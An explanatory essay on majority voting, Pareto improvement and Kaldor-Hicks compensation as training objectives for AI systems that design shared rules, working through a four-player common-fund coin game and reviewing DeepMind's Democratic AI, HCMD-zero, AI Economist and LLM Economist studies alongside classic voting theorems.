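# Majority approval, Pareto improvement and compensation tests as objectives for AI-designed rules

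## Three ways to say that one shared rule is better than another

A tax schedule, a fishing quota and the house rules of an apartment block each bind everyone in a group, and its members seldom agree on which version would be best. Welfare economics studies when one such rule is better than another for the group as a whole. The question now also arises when researchers train AI systems to design rules for groups of people. This training needs an objective, a quantity that the system is trained to maximize, and whoever chooses the objective has to decide what "better for the group" means.

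The most familiar test is majority approval, under which a rule is better than its rival if more than half of those affected vote for it. The test requires very little information, only which of the two rules each person prefers. A voter who would lose a house therefore counts the same as one who would gain a dollar. An optimizer (a program that searches for the highest-scoring option) can also use the vote share, the fraction of voters who choose the rule, as its score, and can keep raising it after the rule has enough votes to win.

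A stricter standard is the Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A single loser disqualifies a change, however small the loss and however large everyone else's gain. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. A Pareto efficient outcome can still be very unequal, as when one person owns everything and would mind giving any of it up.

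The compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks test, differs from Pareto improvement in allowing a change to leave some people worse off. It counts a change as good if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never do. The British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in 1939.

Economists measure gains and losses against a situation they call the baseline. A loser is a person who is worse off under a rule than at the stated baseline, so changing the baseline can turn a loser into a winner under the same rule.

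### Utility, and Robbins's doubts

A more direct standard is to choose the rule that makes people happiest in total, and economists used it for most of the nineteenth century. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the utilitarians of the time thought that utility, a person's degree of satisfaction, could in principle be measured much like weight. Adam's and Eve's utilities were then numbers on a common scale, and the better situation for society was the one with the larger sum.

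This requires two separate assumptions. The first is that utility is cardinal, meaning that the size of the gaps between the numbers is meaningful. Adam's step from tea to coffee can then be twice as large as his step from coffee to wine. Ordinal utility records only the order. If Adam ranks tea below coffee and coffee below wine, the scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 1, 2, 300 describe him equally well. The second assumption is that utility can be compared between people. Even if we had a perfect cardinal scale for Adam and another for Eve, we would not know how many of his units equal one of hers.

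Economists who accepted both assumptions could draw many conclusions about policy. *The Paretian System*, on the HET Website, a history of economic thought, describes how Arthur Pigou and other English economists argued for progressive taxes. An extra pound adds less to a person's satisfaction the more money they already have, so if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises the total. Pareto had objected around 1900 that utility represents only the order of a person's preferences, so it can't be added up across people.

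Lionel Robbins brought the objection into English economics. His *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) held that economists take each person's scale of valuation as given and cannot examine what lies behind it. According to the HET Website, Robbins argued that no scientific fact supported the "equal capacity" on which Pigou's case for redistribution depended. On this view, an economist who recommended redistribution was making a value judgment, which had no place in the science. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, singles out this passage: "Economics deals with ascertainable facts; ethics with valuations and obligations."

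Later writers have often turned this into the stronger claim that comparisons between people are meaningless. Mises Wire, an online magazine of the Austrian school of economics, points out that Robbins did not go that far in a comment he published in 1938. At the start of that comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997) in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he even says he will show how little the disagreement mattered in practice.

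Mongin finds a gap in Robbins's reasoning. Robbins relied on David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Under this principle, an economist cannot derive a recommendation from facts alone, but can still openly add a value judgment to the premises and reason from there. That seems right, and it applies to every criterion defined above. Counting each vote equally is a value judgment, and so is letting a single loser block a change. But the economists of the 1930s hoped for something better than an openly stated premise, namely a standard that people of any political persuasion would have to accept.

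### Kaldor's test and Hicks's test

The Pareto improvement looked like such a standard, because it needs only ordinal utility and no comparison between people. If nobody minds a change and somebody welcomes it, there is no loss to weigh against the gain. But hardly any policy qualifies. As Hicks (1939) explained in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, almost any reform in a market economy changes prices, which helps the people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other.

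Roy Harrod had made this point against Robbins in 1938 with the example of the Corn Laws, British restrictions on imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and harmed people who owned land, and economists had long cited it as a model of sound policy. They could no longer call it that without comparing the buyers' gain with the landowners' loss. Harrod wrote that the economist as an adviser was "completely stultified" if the ban on such comparisons was taken strictly.

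Kaldor replied in a short 1939 note that economists never needed the comparison. They only had to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off than before. Whether the landlords should actually get the money was, he wrote, "a political question" (quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law) and outside the economist's competence.

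Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, a series of blog posts, gives a simple example. A closed country produces 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. It opens its borders, specializes in wine, and ends up with 60 bottles and 50 bolts to consume. However, the skilled cloth-makers now pick grapes for lower pay and can afford less of both. Because there is more of everything, some division of the goods would leave every person better off than before, so the change passes Kaldor's test even if the cloth-makers are never compensated. Anyone can count bottles and bolts, but who deserves them depends on competing values, and Kaldor left that question to politics. As the same series points out, people harmed by a change gain nothing from compensation that is possible but never paid.

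Hicks agreed with Robbins about comparing people's satisfaction and adopted Kaldor's method of avoiding such comparisons. Judging an economy by the satisfaction of its members, he wrote, is like taking a temperature with a great many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could use a thermometer of his own instead, but Hicks dismissed this as the way of the prophet and the social reformer. Averaging the readings would require weights, which the readings cannot determine, and equal weights are only one possible choice. Kaldor's method was to look only for changes that could raise the reading on every thermometer after suitable payments.

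Hicks saw no general reason why the winners should always compensate the losers, but he was more troubled by uncompensated losses than the test alone suggests. He wrote that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name, and he urged economists to consider each reform together with some scheme for compensating the losers.

Hicks's name is also attached to a second version of the test. Under Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could pay the losers to accept it. Under Hicks's, it passes if the losers could not pay the winners to forgo it. HET Website traces this second version to Hicks's papers of 1939 and 1940, although the 1939 article contains only Kaldor's. Kaldor's version compares the old situation with redistributions of the goods available after the change, while Hicks's compares the new situation with redistributions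 of the goods available before it. With several goods, the two versions can give conflicting results, and a change and its reversal can even both pass Kaldor's test. Neither problem can arise when there is only one good to distribute, so a game played for coins is a convenient place to see the criteria at work.

### Four players and a common fund

Four players hold 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. Each decides how many to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. An organizer multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it all back to the players under a rule they know. The game comes from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), in which Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system to find a payback rule that players would vote for.

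Write *e* for a player's endowment, *c* for the player's contribution and *y* for the payout. The player ends the round with

*e* − *c* + *y*

coins. The two rules differ only in *y*. Under the proportional rule, which Koster and colleagues call "libertarian", each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution:

*y* = 1.6 × *c*

If all four contribute everything, the rich player ends with 16 coins and each of the others with 3.2, a total of 25.6.

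The relative rule, "liberal egalitarian" in the original, rewards effort in relation to means. It divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave, *c*/*e*. With *C* for the sum of all contributions and *P* for the sum of all four fractions, the payout is

*y* = 1.6 × *C* × (*c*/*e*) / *P*

A player who gives 2 coins out of 2 therefore earns the same share as a player who gives 10 out of 10. Suppose the rich player, who has little to gain from this, gives only half. Contributions are then 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 coins, and the fund grows to 17.6. The fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3.5, so the rich player receives one seventh of the fund (2.51 coins) and each of the others two sevenths (5.03 coins). With the 5 coins held back, the rich player ends with 7.51, and the four players together have 22.6.

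| Situation | Rich player | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Relative rule, rich player gives half | 7.51 | 5.03 | 22.6 |
| Proportional rule, all give everything | 16 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Proportional rule, then 2 coins from the rich player to each other player | 10 | 5.2 | 25.6 |

Now suppose the group uses the relative rule and someone proposes switching to the proportional rule. The rich player would gain 8.49 coins and each of the other three would lose 1.83. The proposal would lose the vote 3 to 1, and it would not be a Pareto improvement because it leaves three players worse off.

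Yet the change passes both versions of the compensation test. The three losers need a total of 5.49 coins to be as well off as before, and the rich player could pay that out of a gain of 8.49 and still be 3 coins ahead. The three could not pay the rich player to keep the relative rule, because they would have to offer at least 8.49 coins and keeping the rule is worth only 5.49 to them. With a single good the two versions always agree, because a payment moves coins without creating or destroying any. The winners can cover the losses and have something left over exactly when the change increases the total, so both versions compare the total after the change, 25.6 coins, with the total before it, 22.6. The difference of 3 coins is the growth that the group forgoes when the rich player keeps 5 coins out of a fund that would have added 0.6 for every coin put in.

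Suppose next that the rich player really pays 2 coins to each of the others, leaving the four players with 10, 5.2, 5.2 and 5.2. All four prefer this to the relative rule, so the rule plus payment wins by 4 votes to none and is a Pareto improvement. The relative rule, with the rich player holding back, was therefore not Pareto efficient. The criteria don't determine the exact payment, because anything between about 1.83 and 2.83 coins to each of the other players would leave all four better off than under the relative rule. At 2 coins, the rich player keeps 2.49 of the 3 extra coins and each of the others gets 0.17.

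The compensation test approves the switch even if the payment isn't made, because the payment could have left the three poorer players with 5.2 coins each. Without it, they end with 3.2 each.

### How the baseline changes the answer

These comparisons all start with the relative rule already in force. The results change if the starting point is instead a world with no fund, where the players keep their 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins.

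From that starting point, the proportional rule multiplies every holding by 1.6, so it is a Pareto improvement and would win a vote unanimously. The relative rule gives each of the three poorer players 3.03 coins more than they started with but leaves the rich player with 7.51 instead of 10, so the relative rule now fails the Pareto standard. Both sides can truthfully complain of harm, because a switch to the proportional rule would take away coins the poorer players already receive, and the rich player would have been better off without the fund.

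One could defend other baselines too. Koster and colleagues treated an equal division of the fund as the default in their practice rounds. If everyone contributed everything under equal division, each player would end with 6.4 coins. Compared with that baseline, the three poorer players lose even under the relative rule.

The three criteria depend on the baseline to different degrees. In a game with one good, the compensation test ranks the situations by their totals, so the order (25.6, then 22.6, then 16) is the same for any baseline. A vote needs only the two options on the ballot, but the margins by which two rules beat the status quo may not predict which would win a direct contest. The proportional rule beats "no fund" by 4 to 0 and the relative rule does so by only 3 to 1, yet the relative rule beats the proportional rule by 3 to 1. The Pareto standard depends on the baseline most,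 since moving the baseline can turn a forbidden rule into a permitted one without changing any payout.

### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic treats coins as utility. This does not affect the vote or the Pareto standard, which require only that each player prefers more coins to fewer, but it can change a judgment about total welfare. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of a player's coins, identically for all four players, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of individual utilities, is then 6.86 under the relative rule and 6.26 under the proportional rule, which reverses the ranking by total coins.

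That calculation involves the comparison between people that Robbins questioned. Some later economists have been more willing to make it. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* argues that questions of equality and distribution cannot be answered without it. The compensation test is also less neutral than its inventors hoped. In the coin game it gives the same ranking as adding up everybody's coins with equal weights, and Hicks had called equal weights just one possible system. A defender can reply that the test measures only what the winners could afford to pay, not whose coins matter more. That describes the test fairly, but it is a weaker reason for letting the test decide the rule when no compensation will be paid.

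The example also takes the contributions as given. Full contribution under the proportional rule is easy to justify, since every coin a player puts in comes back as 1.6. That the rich player contributes half under the relative rule is an assumption, though Koster and colleagues did find that rich players failed to raise their contributions under it over the rounds. A rich player who cared only about coins would give nothing, because with the others contributing everything, the first coin brings back only about 0.36. The outcome would then be 10, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2, and a switch to the proportional rule would be a Pareto improvement, with the rich player 6 coins better off and the others unaffected. If the rich player instead gave everything, the total would already be 25.6 coins, or 6.4 each, and the rich player could compensate the others for a switch to the proportional rule only by handing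 back the whole gain. How the two rules compare can therefore depend on one player's behavior, which a designer has to predict before applying any of the criteria.

Finally, the example assumes that paying 2 coins to each player doesn't change anyone's behavior. That holds if the payment is a lump sum, a fixed amount that the rich player owes whatever she does. But suppose the organizer raises the 6 coins by taking 37.5 percent of her payout of 16. Each coin she contributes then earns 1.6 and loses 0.6 to the tax, so she only gets back what she put in and has no reason to contribute. If she stays out, there is no payout to tax, and the other three are left with 3.2 coins each. Equitable Growth's *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution* points out that the Kaldor-Hicks principle assumes lump-sum payments, while real redistribution has costs of its own. Hicks had already written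 in 1939 that almost any way of compensating people affects production, and that an economist should not endorse a reform before counting the effects of the compensation along with those of the reform.

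## Training an AI to win votes

Koster and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a payback rule for the common-fund game on players' votes, a method they called Democratic AI. They reasoned that the people who live under a rule should judge it, because experts disagree about fairness and AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative. Real players then voted on the trained rule after playing for money, which makes the study the clearest test of vote share as an objective.

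### From recorded games to a trained rule

In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Nobody explained the payback rules, so the players had to work them out from experience. After ten practice rounds with equal division, they played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another. They then voted for the rule they preferred and played four more rounds.

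The vote worked as a lottery in which a rule's chance of returning in the last four rounds equaled its share of the votes. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance. This removed any reason to vote strategically. It also matched the training objective, which was the total number of votes. Under this objective the fourth vote is worth as much as the third, so the designer still has a reason to satisfy the rich player after satisfying the other three, whereas a designer who only needed to win could ignore that player.

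Training the system on live players would have taken far too many games, so the researchers simulated players by fitting neural networks to records of earlier games. Each network stood in for one person and used everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts to predict how many coins that person would contribute next.

The researchers also needed a rival for the system to run against in training. They defined a family of payback rules with two adjustable settings. One setting determines whether a player's payout depends on coins contributed or on the fraction of the endowment contributed, and the other determines how much it depends on the other players' contributions. The family includes equal division, the proportional rule and the relative rule. In a simulated tournament, the relative rule won the most votes against every opponent, so the researchers chose it as the rival.

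The designer was another neural network. Each round, it received the four endowments and contributions and divided the fund into four shares. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that repeatedly adjusts a program to raise its score. They made 10,000 adjustments, each based on 2,048 simulated votes, then stopped training and tested the network on new people.

### What the simulated voters reward

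In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was payout relative to endowment. For each rule, take a player's payout divided by endowment, *y*/*e*, in every round and add up the ten results. Call the sum *R*. A simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 50 percent when both rules pay the same and flattens near 0 and 100 percent. Its slope is 1.4, and a wide range of other slopes led to similar rules.

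Because the formula divides by endowment, an extra coin does more to win a poor player's vote than a rich player's. One extra coin over the whole game raises *R* by 0.5 for a player with 2 coins a round but by only 0.1 for a player with 10. If both players start out indifferent, the coin raises the probability of voting for the rule to 67 percent for the poor player and 53 percent for the rich player.

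Because the curve flattens at both ends, one player's loss can lower a rule's expected number of votes by at most one, however large the loss is. Suppose that, over ten rounds, rule A pays the rich player 12 coins less than rule B and pays each of the others 4 coins more. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the expected number of votes for A rises from 2 to almost 3. The rich player's probability of supporting A falls to 16 percent, so taking more from her can lower the expected number of votes by only another 0.16.

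The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. A rich player who contributes nothing and receives nothing ends the round with 10 coins. If she contributes all 10 and gets 5 back, she ends with 5, yet the model predicts she will vote for the rule that gave her 5 back. The researchers chose relative payout because it predicted human votes, but it is a poor measure of what a player gains or loses overall.

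These calculations treat contributions as fixed. But in the game, a rich player who receives too little can stop contributing, and this mattered a great deal.

### How real people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 people compared the trained rule with one of three rivals. It received 66.2 percent of the votes against equal division, 60.8 percent against the proportional rule and 54.5 percent against the relative rule.

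The trained rule's narrow lead over the relative rule depended on the endowments. In the two most unequal conditions, where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins each, the trained rule received 47.4 percent of the vote, and Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rules. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, preprint) reports these conditions separately and gives the vote shares that the simulated players had predicted.

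| Endowments | Predicted share against the relative rule | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

In the simulation, the rule had a slim lead in every group. With real players, its results ranged from a clear win in equal groups to a minority of the votes in the most unequal ones. The simulation was good enough for designing a popular rule, but it poorly predicted how popular the rule would be in a particular group.

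The researchers also tested the trained rule against 61 human referees, former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Another 244 people, in groups of four with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, each played one game under a human referee and one under the trained rule. The trained rule won 62.4 percent of their votes. The human referees rewarded poor players too little for giving generously and were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout. They had practiced on only a few games, while the network had trained on millions of simulated ones. But unlike the network, they could remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds.

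### How the rule treats the rich player

The trained rule mostly resembles the relative rule, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment.

This penalty was likely to fall on rich players in particular. Koster and colleagues had found that under the relative rule, poor players quickly learned to contribute while rich players held back, especially when the others in their group were poorer. Under the trained rule, a rich player loses most of her payout if she holds back but still shares in the fund if she gives generously.

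The overall vote shares show that the trained rule was popular, but not whether rich players, who paid for it, approved. Rich players cast one vote in four, so the rule could win up to 75 percent of the vote even if all of them opposed it. The published article charts their votes separately from those of the poorer players but does not state the numbers.

In a survey after the vote, the strongest predictor of a player's choice was which rule they thought would be better for them individually. Koster and colleagues concluded that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested.

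### The version trained on rational players

The researchers trained a second rule without using human data to simulate contributions. They replaced the imitation networks with rational players, who knew the payback rule exactly and changed their contributions each round in whatever direction would raise their own immediate return. These players still voted according to the formula fitted to humans. Training therefore had the same objective for both rules and differed only in how the simulated players chose their contributions.

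When endowments were unequal, the second rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank until the poorer players were also worse off. Of the 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2 percent preferred the original to the one trained on rational players. With equal endowments, there was no reliable difference.

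Koster and colleagues take this as evidence that human data may be crucial for designing such rules. It also helps explain why the original rule treated the rich player better than the other version did, even though its objective gave her no more weight. The imitation networks apparently better predicted how a real person responds when a rule pays her too little, so neglecting her looked likely to lose votes.

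### A minority with nothing to withhold

With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the fund can pay the three poorer players at most 3.2 coins each on average if the rich player withdraws. A higher average requires her contributions. A rule can therefore win the poorer players' votes only by giving her enough to keep her contributing, and she is protected only as far as the majority needs her coins. That may not protect her much. In the earlier worked example, she ended with 7.51 coins under the relative rule, although she could have kept 10 by staying out.

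Another safeguard was that the network had no memory and treated the four seats alike, so it could not learn a rule such as "never pay player 2". But its inputs included the players' endowments, and the version trained on rational players used them to treat richer players differently from poorer ones.

Suppose the game is the same except that 16 coins arrive every round, whatever the players contribute. The rival rule gives each player 4 coins. Another rule gives the rich player nothing and each of the other three 5.33. According to the voting formula, those three will almost certainly vote for this rule and the rich player will almost certainly vote against it, for an expected total of 3.00 votes out of 4. Taking half as much from the rich player would raise the total by only about 0.03 votes, so maximizing votes would only slightly favor the milder rule.

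The result would be the same if the loser were poor. If the fourth player had an endowment of 1 coin instead of 10, a rule that paid her nothing would still get three votes. In the original game she could have hurt the majority by withdrawing, but with 1 coin she has little to withdraw. Real voters might refuse to treat another player this way, since self-interest was not their only motive. Her protection would then depend on the voters' sense of fairness, which the designer would have to predict correctly.

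Koster and colleagues warn that Democratic AI may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from other democratic methods and that, without further innovation, it could favor a majority over a minority group. They consider the problem less acute in their game because they chose endowments that resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. In DeepMind's summary of the work, they say they made sure the minority consisted of the better-endowed players. That choice is reasonable for a study of redistribution, but it means they did not test how a poor minority would fare against a richer majority.

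Koster and colleagues suggest changing the objective so that it protects minorities, as laws often do. In the preprint, they mention combining the vote count with hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups, but they neither recommend nor test such constraints. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt any rule the AI designs.

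Some political theorists object even to calling the method "democratic". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) argue in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* that democracy involves leadership, organized groups and deliberation as well as finding the most popular policy. Much of this objection is to the word, which the researchers could drop without changing the method. The point about deliberation matters more, because people may change their preferences when they hear each other's reasons, and an algorithm that only adds up existing preferences leaves no room for this. In the fund game, a rich player could object to a rule only by contributing less or by casting one of the four votes.

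### Training without a hand-made rival

In the original study, the researchers chose the opponent that the system had to beat. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed this step in *HCMD-zero*. They began with a random payback rule. Each group played two ten-round games under it, and the players voted for the game they preferred. Because the rule was the same both times, the games differed only in how people happened to behave.

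The researchers trained new simulated players on these votes and contributions. They then improved the rule by having it compete for votes against copies of itself, and tested it on new people to collect the next batch of data. After seven cycles, further training brought no meaningful gains. The process used 1,242 recorded games, about a quarter as many as the original study.

In a final test against the relative rule, the new rule received 54.3 percent of the votes. The p-value was just under 0.06, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is weaker evidence than the original study's 54.5 percent. Still, the two methods produced similar rules, and both treat players who give little harshly. In one condition, the poorer players each had 8 coins and contributed 2, while the rich player contributed nothing. The rule from the fourth cycle gave her about 17 percent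 of the fund, and the one from the seventh gave her 6.1 percent.

Removing the hand-made rival does not help an outvoted minority. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that a rule shaped by votes is only as good as the democratic process allows, and they name "dictatorship of the majority" and strategic voting as limits. They consider it an even more important limit that people have to live under unfinished rules while the system collects data. That is acceptable in a game with small stakes, but much less so in a tax system.

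Several of the same researchers reviewed this field in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025). They use the term "group alignment" for the problem of choosing a policy when the people affected disagree. Even when people vote, somebody has to decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. The Democratic AI study recruited people from crowdsourcing platforms in Britain and the United States and gave every vote equal weight. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues suggest sampling stakeholders more carefully or using more sophisticated voting rules, and they accept that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy.

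It also points out that nothing guarantees such a system will withstand manipulation. People who know their behavior will train a future rule may try to influence that rule. Rich players, for instance, could contribute very little during data collection so that the simulations show them as easily deterred from contributing. The trained rule would then offer them better terms than they need.

### Scoring welfare instead of votes

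Researchers can also choose the goal themselves. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy whose members earn money by gathering materials, trading them and building houses. The planner maximized productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is total income before tax. Equality falls as the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rises from 0, when everyone has the same, toward 1, when one person has everything.

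No one votes in this economy, so the planner gains nothing just from pleasing a majority. If equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the planner's objective scores the relative rule above the proportional rule in the earlier coin game, by 20.7 to 16. This matches the result of the vote but not that of the compensation test. The objective can also give little weight to a small minority. When one person has nothing and everyone else has the same income, the Gini coefficient is 1 divided by the number of people. One person having nothing therefore lowers the equality score by 25 percent in a group of four, but by only 1 percent in a group of a hundred.

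An objective chosen by researchers can also lead to rules few people would accept. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the planner set marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for people with low incomes. It returned the revenue in equal payments, which softens the effect on the poor, but Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that such a schedule would be politically acceptable.

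The choice of objective can change which existing policy looks better, so researchers who choose one are already deciding part of a political question. A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), compared the US federal tax schedule with one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez taxes always scored higher on a utilitarian objective, but the federal schedule often scored higher on productivity times equality.

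*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a welfare objective with elections. A language model acting as planner proposed tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers, each played by a language model with its own job and political views. The planner maximized the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income, so a worker earning $20,000 had five times the weight of one earning $100,000. In one version, the workers could also vote each year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. The vote decided who would pursue the welfare objective, and the paper reports that regular voting raised welfare further. Since all the voters were simulated, the result does not show how real taxpayers would vote.

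Two projects also score rules on their outcomes. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) presents a system that writes rules for turning residents' votes into a list of public projects to fund. The system judges these rules by utility and fairness, and the votes serve only as input to them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to share resources among people connected in a network. A simplified version of the planner specifically protects people at the edge of the network from poverty traps, in which those who receive too little can no longer contribute enough to recover.

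*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to Democratic AI, also dropped votes as the training objective. In its game, a planner distributes resources from a common pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned resources grow by 40 percent. The planner maximized the total amount that players kept over the whole game.

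Simple rules did badly. When everyone received equal shares, people returned too little and the pool usually ran dry. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing once was shut out for good. Under this rule, 60 percent of the groups lasted all 40 rounds, but none still had all four players taking part. The trained planner also cut off people who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. It generated about 150 percent more for the players than the proportional rule did, with less inequality. This planner was not trained to win votes. Bringing people back was useful because they could help refill the pool, and that incentive again protects only those who have something to contribute.

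The researchers then reduced the planner's behavior to a simple formula that shares resources almost equally when the pool is full and almost proportionally otherwise. The switch is so abrupt that equal sharing determines only about a tenth of the allocation even when the pool is 90 percent full. A retrained planner later earned more in total, but players clearly preferred the formula, finding it fairer and easier to understand.

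So the rule that produced the most for the group was not the one people liked best. However, each group rated only the rule it had played under. The instructions also explained how the formula worked but described the trained planner only by its goal, so some of the formula's popularity may have come from the explanation.

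## What a vote count measures and what it leaves out

The Democratic AI experiments scored a rule only by the votes it received. Two well-known theorems support this method, at least when the choice is between two options, though it seems crude compared with measuring welfare.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only procedure that meets four conditions. It is decisive, meaning it always gives an answer, though the answer may be a tie. It is anonymous, so two people could swap ballots without changing the result. It is neutral between the options, so if everyone changed sides, the result would too. It is positively responsive, so if the options are tied and one person moves toward an option, that option wins.

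The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option can matter. If the numbers are equal, they stay equal when everyone changes sides, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote breaks the tie and further votes for the same side can't undo its win, so the option with more votes wins.

Giving landowners extra votes would violate anonymity, and requiring two thirds of the votes to change the status quo would violate neutrality. But May considered only procedures based on the direction of each person's preference, so the theorem doesn't show that majority rule is better than a procedure that also takes into account how much each person stands to gain or lose.

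### The chance of getting your way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many votes a committee should require to pass a proposal if a member wants to get her way as often as possible. Rae assumed that she does not yet know what the committee will vote on, and that each member is equally likely to favor or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. Rae's answer was a simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, gave the general proof.

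If the opinions of a five-member committee are as random as coin tosses, each member gets her way 69 percent of the time when a proposal needs three votes, 62.5 percent when it needs four, and 53 percent when it needs all five. Majority rule does best because the larger group always wins. This produces the most winners, so someone who could turn out to be any member has the best chance of being one of them. *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* (2022) traces the ideal of satisfying the most voters to Rousseau and shows that, with an odd number of voters, only majority rule maximizes the expected number who agree with the result. The advantage is smaller in large groups. With 101 members, each gets her way only 54 percent of the time under majority rule.

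Rae assumed that people feel equally strongly about every issue, because he considered the problem of intensity theoretically intractable. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) explain in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* that if getting your way is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, your chance of getting your way is your expected utility. Under Rae's assumption, the larger side always has more utility at stake.

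A vote records only which option each person prefers, so it doesn't require comparing their utilities, and their wealth doesn't affect the result. Suppose a landlord would pay 1,000 coins to turn a playground into a car park, and nine tenants would pay 50 coins each to stop it. Willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain or prevent a change, favors the car park by 1,000 to 450, perhaps only because the tenants are poor. The vote is 9 to 1 against it. People also have no reason to lie in a vote between two options, whereas someone asked to state the size of a loss could gain by exaggerating it.

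### Strength of feeling

Suppose that under a rule, 51 people gain 1 unit of utility each and the other 49 lose 10 units each. The rule wins the vote, but total utility falls by 439 units.

In general, if *m* people gain *g* on average and *k* people lose *l* on average, the total changes by

*m* × *g* − *k* × *l*

If strength of feeling is unrelated to which side people are on, *g* and *l* are about equal and the larger group also has the larger total stake, so majority approval and utilitarian welfare agree. The wider the margin, the more unequal the stakes must be for the two to disagree. In a 51 to 49 vote, the average loss needs to be only a little over 4 percent larger than the average gain, while in a 90 to 10 vote it must be more than nine times as large.

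A landslide is therefore better evidence of a gain in welfare than a narrow win, unless it happened because the whole loss fell on a few people. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare majority rule with other procedures that treat people alike and give them no reason to lie. In many settings, majority rule gives people the highest expected utility before they know what they will prefer. But in some settings where people's preferences are correlated, other procedures are better for everyone. In those settings, the split of the vote can indicate how much is at stake, but the outcome under majority rule depends only on which side is larger.

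### When voting takes effort

People who care more may be more likely to vote. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, show that a majority vote can therefore elect the candidate who gives the higher total welfare, even when 90 percent of people favor the opponent and the other 10 percent feel more than nine times as strongly.

In their model, voting costs each person some time or trouble. A person votes if this cost is smaller than what she would gain from her side's victory multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. If costs are spread evenly from zero upward, the expected votes for candidates A and B satisfy

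votes for A / votes for B = (*N*<sub>A</sub> × *v*<sub>A</sub>) / (*N*<sub>B</sub> × *v*<sub>B</sub>) × (*π*<sub>A</sub> / *π*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of supporters, *v* is how much they care on average, and *π* is the chance that one more vote for their side changes the result. The first fraction compares the total stakes of the two sides. The second favors whichever side is behind, because a vote for that side is more likely to change the result.

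Suppose A's supporters have more at stake in total but A is behind. Both fractions would then be greater than 1, so A would have to be ahead, which is a contradiction. The side with more at stake must therefore expect more votes, and in a very large electorate it almost certainly wins. The underdog effect narrows the gap between the two sides but cannot reverse it. In the 51 to 49 example, the first fraction is 51/490, or about 0.1.

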